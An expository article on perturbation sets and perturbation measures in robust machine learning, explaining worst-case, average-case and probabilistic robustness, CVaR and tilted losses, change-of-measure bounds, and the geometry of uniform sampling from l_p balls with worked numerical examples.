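# Perturbation Sets and Perturbation Measures in Robust Learning

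## What a perturbation set and a perturbation measure are

Robust learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with building classifiers that stay correct when their inputs change slightly. A classifier is a function h that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "ship". A labelled input is a pair (x, y), where y is the correct label. A perturbation is a small change to x. Neural networks that label ordinary photographs accurately often mislabel altered copies that look the same to a person. Researchers call these copies adversarial examples.

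Zhao (2025) points out in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that most work on robustness concerns the worst case, where the classifier must withstand every change in some set. A newer line of work requires only that it withstand most of them. The worst-case requirement needs only the set, but "most" has no meaning until someone also decides how much each part of the set counts.

### The set

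CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an input x consists of d = 3,072 numbers. Each number is an integer from 0 to 255, which programs usually divide by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1. A perturbation is then a vector δ of 3,072 numbers, and the perturbed copy is x + δ.

Researchers usually measure the size of δ with an l_p norm, (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). For p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and for p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length. For p = infinity the norm is the largest absolute change. The l_p ball of radius ε contains every δ with norm at most ε. It is a cube for p = infinity, a round ball for p = 2 and a cross-polytope (the many-dimensional relative of the octahedron) for p = 1. The choice of p determines which changes count as small.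 The cube allows every colour value to change by up to ε at once, while the cross-polytope allows one value to change by ε only if all the others stay the same.

The perturbation set is the collection of changes that the robustness requirement allows. For CIFAR-10 it is usually the l_infinity ball of radius 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses this set for CIFAR-10 and an l_infinity ball of radius 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Even if we count only whole steps (and ignore the limits at 0 and 255), each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture has 17 options, so one picture has about 10^3,780 perturbed copies. That is too many to check one by one, so in practice people search the set for a harmful perturbation, derive a bound that covers all of it, or sample from it.

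The set need not be a norm ball. Some of the studies Zhao surveys use rotations and translations of an image, and one changes characters in the text prompt given to an image generator.

### The measure

A perturbation measure is a probability distribution over the perturbation set. It gives each region of the set a weight, and the weights add up to one. The uniform measure gives equal weight to regions of equal volume. On the l_infinity ball it is very easy to sample: draw each of the 3,072 changes independently, anywhere between −8/255 and 8/255 with equal chance. (On the l_2 and l_1 balls the changes are not independent, because a large change to one value leaves less of the budget for the rest.)

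The weights can describe how often each perturbation occurs, in which case the measure models a noise source and can be compared with recordings of that noise. They can also express how much each perturbation matters. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) allow for both readings in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Their method estimates the probability of failure under an "input model", such as the uniform measure on an l_p ball, and they note that the model could also reflect that some failures do more damage than others. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) lean further towards the second reading in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. They consider it typically infeasible to model accurately the perturbations a classifier will meet, and advise choosing a distribution that reflects what one wants to be robust to. Data on sensor noise can refute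 a measure meant to describe that noise, but not, on their own, one that expresses priorities.

The measure also has to fit the set. A Gaussian distribution puts some weight outside every ball, so it must be truncated to be a measure on an l_p ball in the strict sense. Conversely, if a measure gives no weight to some part of the set, a classifier can fail everywhere in that part without any effect on its score. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, exclude both mismatches when they compare measure-based learning with adversarial training, which trains on perturbations found by a search for high loss. They require the measure at each data point to put no weight outside the ε-ball and its support to cover the ball. They also require that, when the balls of different data points overlap, any region within one point's ball that has zero weight under that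 point's measure also has zero weight under the other points' measures. The uniform measure on a Euclidean ball meets all of these conditions.

### Sets around points, and families of functions

Papers write the perturbation set in two ways. One assigns each input x a set U(x) of all its permitted perturbed copies. For a norm ball, U(x) is the ball centred at x. The other uses a family G of functions, each of which turns any input into a perturbed copy. For a norm ball, G contains one function g(x) = x + δ for every δ in the ball centred at the origin.

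In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari describe perturbations by a set G of functions instead of a set U(x) of permitted copies of each input x, and prove that the two descriptions are equivalent. Given the functions, U(x) is the set of all values g(x) for g in G. Given the sets, G consists of one function for each input x and each permitted copy z, which sends x to z and every other input t to an arbitrary member of U(t). Every permitted copy of x is then g(x) for some g in G, and no function produces a copy that U forbids, so the two descriptions agree at every input.

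This equivalence covers only sets. When Raman and colleagues add a measure μ over G, they fix it at training time for all inputs. The draw of g from μ therefore does not depend on x, and it induces a measure μ_x on the perturbed copies of x. If the functions in G only add δ to x, then μ_x is the same noise distribution at every input, shifted by x.

A single fixed measure cannot describe noise whose character depends on the input. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of camera noise, which can grow in the darker regions of an image, and motion blur, which can depend on how fast the object moves. A fixed measure does describe constant background vibration or temperature drift well, because these affect all camera inputs alike. To cover input-dependent noise, many papers index the measure by the input. Bungert and colleagues write this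 as a family m_x with one distribution per point, and others write it as p(·|x).

How far a fixed μ rules out input-dependent perturbations depends on how rich G is. Take the functions g(x) = (1 + c)x, with c uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The measure over c is the same for every image, but a colour value of 0.8 can move by 0.08 while a value of 0.1 can move by only 0.01, because the functions themselves scale the change with the input. With the more common additive family, a fixed μ gives every input the same distribution of changes. If the measure can instead vary with the input, an unrestricted family m_x could place all its weight on the most harmful perturbation of each input, which is equivalent to the worst case. Raman and colleagues accordingly describe input-dependent measures as a future direction between their own model and adversarial robustness.

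### Four risks

Let F(x, y) be the failure probability at a labelled input (x, y), which is the probability that h(g(x)) ≠ y when g is drawn from μ. Let 1{…} equal 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Each of the four basic risks is an expected loss over the data distribution, and they differ only in the loss they assign to a labelled input.

| Risk | Loss at (x, y) | Ingredients |
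|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1{h(x) ≠ y} | neither set nor measure |
| Worst-case (adversarial) | sup over g in G of 1{h(g(x)) ≠ y} | the set |
| Average-case | F(x, y) | the measure |
| ρ-tolerant | 1{F(x, y) > ρ} | the measure and a tolerance ρ |

The worst-case loss is 1 if any permitted perturbation causes a mistake. The average-case loss is the error rate under random perturbations, and it becomes the standard loss if the measure shrinks to a point mass at the unperturbed input. Robey and colleagues introduced the ρ-tolerant loss, which is 1 only when the probability of a mistake exceeds ρ, and they call this requirement probabilistic robustness. Raman and colleagues describe it as a contest with a lazy adversary who samples from G because he cannot search all of it. Setting ρ = 0 almost restores the worst-case loss, but an error region with no volume, such as a single point, has probability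 zero under the uniform measure and still counts as a failure in the worst case. Other losses lie between the average and worst cases, such as CVaR, the average loss over the worst ρ fraction of perturbations.

The average-case and tolerant risks can rank classifiers differently even under one measure. Suppose classifier A fails on 4% of the perturbations at every input, and classifier B fails on all perturbations at 4% of the inputs and on none elsewhere. Both have an average-case risk of 0.04. With ρ = 0.05, A has a tolerant risk of 0 and B has a tolerant risk of 0.04. A's worst-case risk is 1, and B's is 0.04. Someone worried about an attacker should therefore prefer B, but someone worried only about random noise may well prefer A, because it is correct on 96% of the perturbations at every input.

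Wang, Webb and Rainforth make a similar point with medical scans to which the equipment adds random noise. One network withstands every permitted perturbation on 80% of the scans, but random noise often causes it to misclassify the remaining 20%. A second network withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, but withstands every permitted perturbation on far fewer scans. If noise causes errors half the time on the first network's remaining 20%, that network gets 10% of cases wrong, compared with 5% for the second, even though the first has the lower worst-case risk. The argument depends on the noise really being random.

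Definitions also differ in what counts as a failure. Webb and colleagues compare the prediction on the perturbed copy with the prediction on the original. By this definition, a network that always returns the same wrong label is perfectly robust. This is one reason Wang, Webb and Rainforth instead compare the prediction on the perturbed copy with the true label y, as in the table. This works only if y is still the right label for every permitted copy, so the set must be small enough that no perturbation turns the picture into something else.

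### One set, three measures

A case with one dimension shows how much the measure can decide. Let the perturbation δ be a single number and let the set be the interval from −1 to 1. A classifier labels the input correctly for every δ up to 0.9 and wrongly from 0.9 to 1. Now compare three measures on this interval:

- the uniform measure, with density 1/2 everywhere;
- a measure peaked at the centre, with density 1 − |δ|;
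- a measure peaked at the ends, with density |δ|.

Under the uniform measure the failure probability is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. Under the centre-peaked measure it is the area of a small triangle with base 0.1 and height 0.1, which is 0.005. Under the end-peaked measure it is (1 − 0.81)/2 = 0.095. With a tolerance of ρ = 0.05, the classifier passes easily under the centre-peaked measure and fails under the end-peaked one. Under the uniform measure the failure probability equals ρ, and the classifier passes only because the loss applies when that probability is strictly greater than ρ. The set, the classifier and the tolerance are the same in all three cases, and the worst-case loss is 1 regardless of the measure.

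The end-peaked measure is not always the strictest. For example, another measure is stricter for a classifier whose errors lie between 0.02 and 0.12, close to the unperturbed input.

| Where the classifier errs | Uniform | Peaked at the centre | Peaked at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ from 0.9 to 1 | 0.050 (at the limit) | 0.005 (passes) | 0.095 (fails) |
| δ from 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.050 (at the limit) | 0.093 (fails) | 0.007 (passes) |

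The two peaked measures now give opposite results for each classifier. The uniform measure gives the same result for both classifiers because it depends only on the length of the error region.

The choice of set still matters, and a larger set can lower the tolerant loss. If we widen the interval to run from −2 to 2, keep the measure uniform, and assume that the first classifier makes no mistakes in the added parts, its failure probability drops from 0.05 to 0.025. This happens because the uniform measure spreads the same total weight over a longer interval. Enlarging the set can never lower the worst-case loss, since the larger set still contains all the old perturbations.

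### Where the idea came from

Training on noisy copies of the data is decades old. Wang, Webb and Rainforth cite work on it from 1988, and Robey and colleagues trace the average-case objective to a 1992 paper. The usual purpose was to improve accuracy on clean data. Vicinal risk minimization generalized the practice. Ordinary training treats the data distribution as a collection of point masses, one at each training example. The vicinal principle, which Vapnik proposed in 1999, replaces these with small distributions around each example, which Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018) call "vicinal functions". *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, by Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, showed that this framework covers several existing methods, including support vector machines and ridge regression. The vicinal objective is formally an average-case risk on the training set, but it was meant to give a better estimate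 of the standard risk.

The tolerance ρ has a different origin in chance constraints, which operations research has used since the 1950s and control theory adopted later. These constraints require a design to meet its specification with high probability, rather than under every conceivable disturbance. Robey and colleagues name both fields as forerunners and adopt their premise that a few rare events account for a disproportionate share of the drawbacks of worst-case solutions.

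Wang, Zhang and colleagues credit Webb and colleagues with the first formal definition of neural network robustness as a probability under a perturbation distribution. The terminology was not settled at first. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) used "probabilistic robustness" for a network that is robust with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs it receives, so ε there is a probability, not a radius. In 2022 Robey and colleagues built the set, the measure and the tolerance into a training objective. Raman and colleagues then extended the tolerant loss from additive perturbations to arbitrary perturbation functions, and asked which classes of classifiers remain learnable under it.

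That question uses two terms from learning theory. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary two-label classification, a learner can nearly match the accuracy of the best classifier in the class from a limited number of random examples exactly when this dimension is finite. A proper learner must output a classifier from the class it is compared against, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote over several members of the class.

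## How a measure is turned into a robust loss

For a fixed classifier and labelled input (x, y), drawing the perturbation δ from the measure μ makes the loss at the perturbed input a random variable L. A robust loss replaces the distribution of L with a single number, and the risk is the average of that number over the data. The average-case loss uses the mean of L, and the worst-case loss uses its supremum (the least upper bound over the whole perturbation set). Losses between these two differ mainly in how much extra weight they give to harmful perturbations.

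If L is the 0-1 loss, it equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Training usually needs a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. With two labels, the classifier is wrong when the cross-entropy exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that L has this distribution:

| Loss L | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
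| Probability under μ | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Prediction | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |

The mean loss is 0.29 and the failure probability is 0.04. Suppose also that the loss is 20 at a single perturbation, which has probability zero. The supremum is then 20.

### Value at risk and CVaR

The ρ-essential supremum is the smallest number u such that L exceeds u with probability at most ρ. Robey and colleagues obtain it by relaxing the supremum, which must bound the loss at every perturbation, to a bound that may fail on perturbations with total probability up to ρ. In finance it is called value at risk. In the example, L exceeds 0.1 with probability 0.10 and exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.04, so for ρ = 0.05 the value is 0.5. For the 0-1 loss, the ρ-essential supremum equals the ρ-tolerant loss.

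This loss uses the measure only to find a cut-off, so the value at risk in the example stays at 0.5 even if the top loss rises from 8 to 8,000. It also does not generally recover the average-case objective. Setting ρ = 1/2 gives the median of the loss, which can differ from the mean. Robey and colleagues state that the two objectives match when the measure is symmetric, as the uniform and Gaussian distributions are, but symmetric perturbations do not guarantee a symmetric loss. The median in the example is 0.1 and the mean is 0.29, and a suitable loss function on an interval would produce this distribution under the uniform measure.

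CVaR, as an average over the worst ρ fraction of perturbations, does depend on how large the losses beyond the cut-off are. For ρ = 0.05, the worst 5% in the example consists of the 1% with loss 8, the 3% with loss 3, and another 1% taken from those with loss 0.5. The average is (0.08 + 0.09 + 0.005)/0.05 = 3.5. A common definition, the expected loss given that L is at least the value at risk, would give 2.0 here, because it includes all of the perturbations with loss 0.5. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) also gives a formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, that works even when single values of the loss have positive probability:

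CVaR_ρ(L) = min over a of { a + E[(L − a)₊]/ρ }.

Here (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example a = 0.5 attains the minimum, which is 0.5 + 0.15/0.05 = 3.5. Robey and colleagues build their training algorithm on this formula because it is convex in a and needs only sampled perturbations. They also cite a theorem that CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the ρ-essential supremum. (They label CVaR by 1 − ρ, so their level 0.95 is the tail fraction 0.05.)

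At ρ = 1, CVaR is the mean. As ρ approaches zero it rises to the essential supremum, which is 8 in the example.

Estimates from samples can be lower than the true CVaR. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives a formula in which the CVaR of n sampled losses is the largest of them when ρ is at most 1/n. With 100 samples and ρ = 0.01, the estimate is therefore the largest sampled loss. The true CVaR in the example is 8, but there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 samples has that loss, and then the estimate is at most 3.

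### L^q norms and tilted losses

The L^q norm of the loss is (E[L^q])^(1/q). *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a sliding scale of robustness. The exponent q applies to the loss and is unrelated to the p of an l_p ball. At q = 1 the norm is the mean loss. At q = 10 it is 5.05 in the example, and the 1% of perturbations with loss 8 account for more than 99.9% of E[L^q].

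Rice and colleagues use Gaussian noise to argue for intermediate values of q. The worst case means little because a Gaussian perturbation can be arbitrarily large, but typical draws are rarely harmful enough to test a classifier properly. An intermediate q gives harmful perturbations more influence on the loss without letting the very rarest ones determine it entirely.

The norm is hard to compute because plain sampling often misses the perturbations that contribute most to it. With 20 draws, the chance of missing the top 1% is 82%, and the estimate then cannot exceed 3. Rice and colleagues therefore raise an exponent s in equal steps from 0 to q. At each step they draw a perturbation with density proportional to L^s times the density of μ, and at the end they take the geometric mean of the sampled losses. The first draw comes from μ, and later draws concentrate increasingly where the loss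 is high. For differentiable losses they use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients.

The exponentially tilted loss is (1/t) log E[e^(tL)], where L is the original loss. Li, Beirami and colleagues defined it over training examples in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), where a positive t gives high-loss examples more influence and a negative t gives them less. They left its use against adversarial perturbations to future work. Robey and colleagues take the expectation over perturbations. Their tilted loss approaches the mean of L over perturbations as t approaches zero, and the essential supremum as t grows.

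In the example, the tilted loss at t = 1 is 3.45, almost the same as CVaR at ρ = 0.05, but the two losses weight the perturbations differently. In the gradient of the tilted loss, each perturbation has a weight proportional to e^(tL), so the 1% of perturbations with loss 8 get about 95% of the weight, compared with 20% under CVaR.

Robey and colleagues object that the tilted loss has unstable gradients for large t, and that neither q nor t is clearly related to the resulting classifier's robustness. The tilt also depends on the scale of the loss. If every loss doubles, CVaR and the L^q norm double, but the tilted loss at t = 1 goes from 3.45 to 11.39. The parameter ρ is easier to interpret because it is a fraction of the perturbations, measured by μ.

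| Loss | Mild setting | Middle setting | Strict setting | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-essential supremum (ρ = 0.1, 0.05, 0.01) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| CVaR (ρ = 0.1, 0.05, 0.01) | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| L^q norm (q = 2, 10, 100) | 0.97 | 5.05 | 7.64 | 8 |
| Tilted loss (t = 0.1, 1, 10) | 0.34 | 3.45 | 7.54 | 8 |
| Ramp (ρ = 0.1, 0.05, 0.01) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

### The ramp

The last row of the table uses the 0-1 loss, which counts only mistakes. The failure probability F then determines the distribution of L, so each of the losses above becomes a function of F. The ρ-essential supremum is 0 when F ≤ ρ and 1 when F > ρ. The L^q norm becomes F^(1/q), and the tilted loss becomes (1/t) log(1 + F(e^t − 1)).

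With a 0-1 loss, CVaR becomes the ramp, min(F/ρ, 1). Bungert and colleagues prove this from the formula that expresses CVaR as a minimum over a. The expression being minimized is piecewise linear in a, with kinks only at a = 0 and a = 1, so its minimum lies at one of them. Its value is F/ρ at a = 0 and 1 at a = 1, and the smaller of the two is the ramp.

The ramp is the smallest concave function that lies above the step. It is positive at nonzero failure rates F where the step is 0, so with F = 0.04 and ρ = 0.05 the ρ-tolerant loss is 0 but the ramp is 0.8. Its slope is never more than 1/ρ, and Raman and colleagues use this bound to prove learnability. At ρ = 1 the ramp is the average-case loss. Bungert and colleagues point out that no value of ρ turns it into the standard loss, because it gives the unperturbed input no special weight.

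### Errors on sets of measure zero

None of these losses reaches 20, the true supremum in the example, because a set of perturbations with probability zero (a null set) cannot affect an expectation or a failure probability. Even at ρ = 0, the result is only the essential supremum.

Bungert and colleagues show how far the risk based on the essential supremum can differ from the worst-case risk. In their example, two equally likely data points lie in the plane more than 2ε apart, the left one with label 0 and the right one with label 1. A classifier gives label 1 to the left data point and to everything right of the midpoint, and label 0 elsewhere. Its only mistake within ε of either data point is at the left point itself. Under the uniform measure on the ε-disc, the failure probability is therefore zero at both data points, so the risk based on the essential supremum is 0. The worst-case risk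 and the ordinary error rate are both 1/2.

The supremum and the essential supremum agree when the loss is continuous in δ and the measure gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of every point in the set. A high loss at one perturbation then extends to a small region of positive weight around it. For the 0-1 loss, the two agree if a mistake at one perturbation always comes with mistakes on a nearby region of positive weight. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition whenever a wrong label scores strictly higher than the right one, because their scores are continuous in the input.

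Continuity matters here because a discontinuous classifier could mislabel every picture that can be stored with 256 steps per colour value, and its measured robustness would not change. Only finitely many such pictures exist, so together they have probability zero under the continuous uniform measure. For networks, null sets are mostly a theoretical problem, but error regions with very small positive probability are a practical one. A region of probability 10⁻⁵⁰ counts in full towards the essential supremum, yet random sampling will not find it.

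The two criteria can also have the same lowest achievable risk even when they assign different risks to particular classifiers. Bungert and colleagues show that the lowest risk under the essential supremum equals the lowest worst-case risk if every measurable classifier is allowed and the measures satisfy their conditions on support and overlap. The uniform measure on a Euclidean ball satisfies these conditions. They prove the result by changing any given classifier on a null set so that its new worst-case risk is no higher than its old risk under the essential supremum.

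However, a classifier that attains the minimum under the essential supremum may not attain it in the worst case. Another of their examples, with ε = 1, has data points on a line at 0, 0.8 and 2.2, with labels 0, 0 and 1 and probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. (The positions are one choice that fits their conditions.) A classifier gives label 1 to the interval from 1.2 to 3.2 and to the single point 0.8, and label 0 elsewhere. Under the essential supremum, only the data point at 0.8 fails, and the risk of 1/5 is the lowest possible. In the worst case, the data point at 0 also fails, because an adversary can move it to 0.8, and the risk is 3/5. Changing the classifier's label at 0.8 to 0 would prevent this second failure, but it would also change the prediction on a real data point.

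Bungert and colleagues propose fixing this by changing the measure. If each measure also gives weight to the data points inside its ball, for example by mixing the uniform measure equally with the data distribution inside the ball, the error at 0.8 no longer has probability zero for the data point at 0. They prove that if the minimizers of the ramp risk converge to a classifier as ρ goes to zero, that classifier also minimizes the worst-case risk, possibly after a change on a null set.

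### Carrying a guarantee to another measure

Suppose that a classifier has a small failure probability under μ, but the real noise follows another measure ν on the same set. Let w be the density of ν relative to μ, so that w(δ) = 3 means that ν gives three times as much weight as μ to a small region around δ. If E is the set of perturbations that cause a mistake, then

F_ν = ∫_E w dμ ≤ K · μ(E) = K · F_μ, whenever w ≤ K everywhere.

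A classifier that meets a tolerance of ρ under μ therefore meets a tolerance of Kρ under ν. A smaller constant works for every classifier only if w stays below it almost everywhere, because a classifier's mistakes could all lie where w is largest.

A constant-factor bound holds in only one direction. On the interval from −1 to 1, the end-peaked density |δ| is at most twice the uniform density, so a uniform failure probability of 0.05 guarantees at most 0.10 under the end-peaked measure. The classifier that errs between 0.9 and 1 nearly reaches this limit, at 0.095. In the other direction, the uniform density is 1/(2|δ|) times the end-peaked density. A classifier that fails for |δ| < 0.05 has a failure probability of 0.0025 under the end-peaked measure and 0.05 under the uniform one, which is 20 times as much. This factor grows without limit as the error region around zero narrows.

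Without a finite K there is no proportional guarantee, but a weaker one may still hold. In this case, the uniform failure probability is at most the square root of the end-peaked one. If ν gives positive weight to a set that is null under μ, even this weaker kind of guarantee fails, because F_μ can be zero while F_ν is positive.

Even a finite K may be useless in high dimensions. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture independently follows a scaled version of the end-peaked measure, the density relative to the uniform measure on the cube reaches 2^3,072, or about 10^925, near the corners. The bound then gives no information unless the uniform failure probability is below 10⁻⁹²⁵.

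### CVaR as a worst case over measures

CVaR at tail fraction ρ is also the largest mean loss under any measure Q whose density relative to μ is at most 1/ρ. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) applies this to sequences of decisions, where an adversary may multiply the probability of each outcome by at most η while keeping the total probability at one. The largest mean loss the adversary can cause is CVaR at tail fraction 1/η.

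The proof has two steps. For any number a and any permitted Q,

E_Q[L] ≤ a + E_Q[(L − a)₊] ≤ a + E_μ[(L − a)₊]/ρ.

CVaR is the minimum of the last expression over a, so the expected loss under any permitted Q is at most CVaR. Q attains this bound if it has density 1/ρ where L is above the value at risk, density zero where L is below it, and the remaining weight where L equals it.

When the loss takes finitely many values, as in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the adversary may raise the probability of each value to at most its original probability divided by the tail fraction ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the loss of 8 can have a weight of up to 0.2 and the loss of 3 a weight of up to 0.6. The adversary maximizes the mean loss by using both weights in full and putting the remaining 0.2 on the loss of 0.5. The mean is then 1.6 + 1.8 + 0.1 = 3.5, as before.

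CVaR is one case of a general theorem. A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions: higher losses never lower it, adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to the risk, multiplying the loss by a positive factor multiplies the risk by it, and the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. As *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains, every coherent risk measure is an extreme value of the mean over some set of measures. For losses it is the maximum. The tilted loss is not coherent, because it fails the condition on scaling, but it has a related form. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, write it as

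max over Q of { E_Q[L] − KL(Q‖μ)/t },

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖μ) is the mean, under Q, of the logarithm of Q's density relative to μ. The adversary may choose a very high density somewhere but pays for it. In the example with t = 1, the best Q has a density of about 95 on the perturbations with loss 8, where CVaR at ρ = 0.05 would allow only 20. The mean loss under this Q is 7.63, and a penalty of 4.18 brings it down to 3.45.

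The constraints on the adversary explain the limits of CVaR. At ρ = 1 the adversary must use μ itself. As ρ falls to zero, the cap on the density disappears, but Q must still assign zero weight to any set that is null under μ, so the limit is 8. An adversary who may choose any measure can put all the weight on the single perturbation with loss 20, which recovers the worst case.

For the 0-1 loss, the same argument shows that the ramp is the density-ratio bound with K = 1/ρ, capped at one. If a picture has a ramp loss of 0.8 at ρ = 0.05, no measure Q with density at most 20 relative to μ makes the classifier fail on that picture more than 80% of the time. The adversary may choose a different Q for each picture, so the ramp risk allows for some noise that depends on the input, even if μ does not.

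### A change of measure that reverses a ranking

Take one CIFAR-10 picture and the l_infinity ball of radius 8/255, and consider two measures on it. The grain measure is the uniform one, which changes every colour value independently. The brightness measure draws one number uniformly between −8 and 8 steps and adds it to every colour value. Now compare two classifiers:

- Classifier A mislabels the picture when its average colour value rises by more than 4 steps.
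- Classifier B mislabels it when the changes to horizontally neighbouring values of the same colour differ by more than 2 steps on average.

Under the grain measure, the independent changes nearly cancel, so the change in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.083 steps. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables, puts A's failure probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁶. B almost always fails, because the changes to two neighbouring values differ by 5.3 steps on average. Under the brightness measure, the average rises by more than 4 steps a quarter of the time, while neighbouring values always change by the same amount.

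| Failure probability | Grain | Brightness | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | practically 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Classifier B | practically 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, A passes and B fails under the grain measure, and switching to the brightness measure reverses the results. The perturbation set is the same in both cases, and the worst-case loss is 1 for both classifiers. Choosing a different loss would not settle which classifier is more robust. With the 0-1 loss, every measure-based loss in this section is a non-decreasing function of the failure probability, so on a single picture none of them can be lower for the classifier that fails more often under the chosen measure.

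The density-ratio bound cannot transfer a guarantee between the grain and brightness measures in either direction. All the brightness changes lie on a single line through the cube. The grain measure gives this line probability zero because the line has no volume, and the brightness measure gives probability zero to everything off it. An equal mixture of the two measures avoids the problem because each has density at most 2 relative to the mixture. A classifier that fails with probability 0.02 under the mixture therefore fails with probability at most 0.04 under grain or brightness alone.

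## How the uniform measure on an l_p ball behaves in high dimension

In high dimension, most of the volume of an l_p ball lies in places that a drawing of a disc or a square does not suggest, so the uniform measure is less neutral than it sounds. For example, the grain measure on the cube hardly changes the average colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture. Round balls and cross-polytopes behave similarly, and the usual method of sampling from them shows why.

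### Drawing a point from the ball

The cube is easy to sample. For other values of p, drawing points from the surrounding cube and keeping those that fall inside the ball is impractical in high dimension, because almost all of them fall outside. *Geometry of ℓ_p^n-balls* (Prochno, Thäle and Turchi, 2018) gives Dirichlet's formula for the volume of the l_p ball of radius 1, which is (2Γ(1 + 1/p))^d / Γ(1 + d/p), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For p = 2 and d = 3,072, only about one draw in 10^4,390 would land in the ball.

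Barthe, Guédon and colleagues (2005), in *A probabilistic approach to the geometry of the ℓ_p^n-ball*, prove that a much simpler recipe works for every finite p:

1. Draw d independent numbers g₁, …, g_d with density proportional to e^(−|t|^p).
2. Draw one more number Z from the exponential distribution with mean 1.
3. Divide each gᵢ by (|g₁|^p + … + |g_d|^p + Z)^(1/p) and multiply by ε.

The numbers in the first step are Gaussian for p = 2 and Laplace (two-sided exponential) for p = 1. Without Z, the third step would divide the vector by its own norm and put every point on the boundary. Z moves the point inwards by a very small random amount, because Z averages 1 while the sum it is added to averages d/p, or 1,536 for p = 2.

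When p is a whole number, an equivalent method is to draw a random point on the boundary of the l_p ball in d + p dimensions and drop p of its coordinates. For example, dropping two coordinates from a random point on a sphere in 3,074 dimensions gives a uniform point in the 3,072-dimensional l_2 ball.

Calafiore, Dabbene and Tempo (1998), in *Uniform Sample Generation in ℓ_p Balls for Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, showed how to draw uniform samples from ℓ_p balls of real and complex vectors, to study the probabilistic robustness of control systems with bounded uncertainty.

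### Nearly all of the mass lies at the boundary

Let R be the norm of a sampled perturbation divided by ε. Shrinking a ball by a factor r multiplies its volume by r^d, so R is at most r with probability r^d for every p. Equivalently, R has the same distribution as U^(1/d), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Prochno and colleagues use this form in their sampling recipe, which divides the vector of gᵢ by its norm and then multiplies it by U^(1/d).

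| Radius of the inner ball | Its weight for d = 2 | Its weight for d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ε | 25% | 10⁻⁹²⁵ |
| 0.9 ε | 81% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ |
| 0.99 ε | 98% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.999 ε | 99.8% | 4.6% |
| 0.9999 ε | 99.98% | 74% |

The mean of R is d/(d + 1), or 0.9997 here, and its standard deviation is about 1/d. *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting* (2025), which perturbs a network's weights instead of its inputs, uses this concentration to justify reusing one set of samples for both a ball and its boundary. (For a ball of radius √d, its exact formula makes the variance of the norm about 1/d, not 1/(3d) as it goes on to state.)

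Suppose that a classifier mislabels a picture and every perturbed copy within 0.99 ε of it, but correctly labels the copies in the outer shell. Its failure probability is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it meets almost any tolerance. With ρ = 0.01, the region of error could extend to 99.85% of the radius and the classifier would still pass. If a classifier is instead correct up to 0.99 ε and wrong in the outer shell, it withstands every attack of size at most 0.99 ε but fails on practically every random perturbation.

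Both classifiers are contrived, although some classifiers with misclassified centres do minimize a measure-based risk. In ordinary cases too, sampling from the uniform measure tests perturbations of a single size, so a result at radius ε implies little about slightly smaller radii. The density of the uniform measure on the 0.99 ε ball is 1/0.99^3,072, or about 3 × 10¹³, times the density of the uniform measure on the ε ball. This ratio is the constant K in the density-ratio bound, so the bound is useless unless the failure probability at ε is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

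A different measure on the same ball avoids this. For example, one can keep the random direction but draw the radius uniformly between 0 and ε. The points within ε/2 of the center then have total weight 1/2, and the first classifier fails 99% of the time. The drawback is that the noise is weaker on average.

A point can be near the boundary of the cube without being near a corner, because only one coordinate has to be close to its limit. In a typical draw from the CIFAR-10 cube, about 31 of the 3,072 changes exceed 99% of the limit, while the average absolute change is half the limit. If the changes are restricted to whole numbers from −8 to 8, about one perturbation in 10^167 has every change strictly between −8 and 8.

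### How far one value moves

The variance of a single coordinate measures how strong the noise is. For the cube it is ε²/3, because each coordinate is uniform between −ε and ε.

Dropping two coordinates from a uniform random point on the sphere of radius ε in d + 2 dimensions gives a uniform random point in the d-dimensional l_2 ball of radius ε. The squares of the d + 2 coordinates add up to ε² and have equal means by symmetry, so each coordinate of the point in the ball has mean square ε²/(d + 2).

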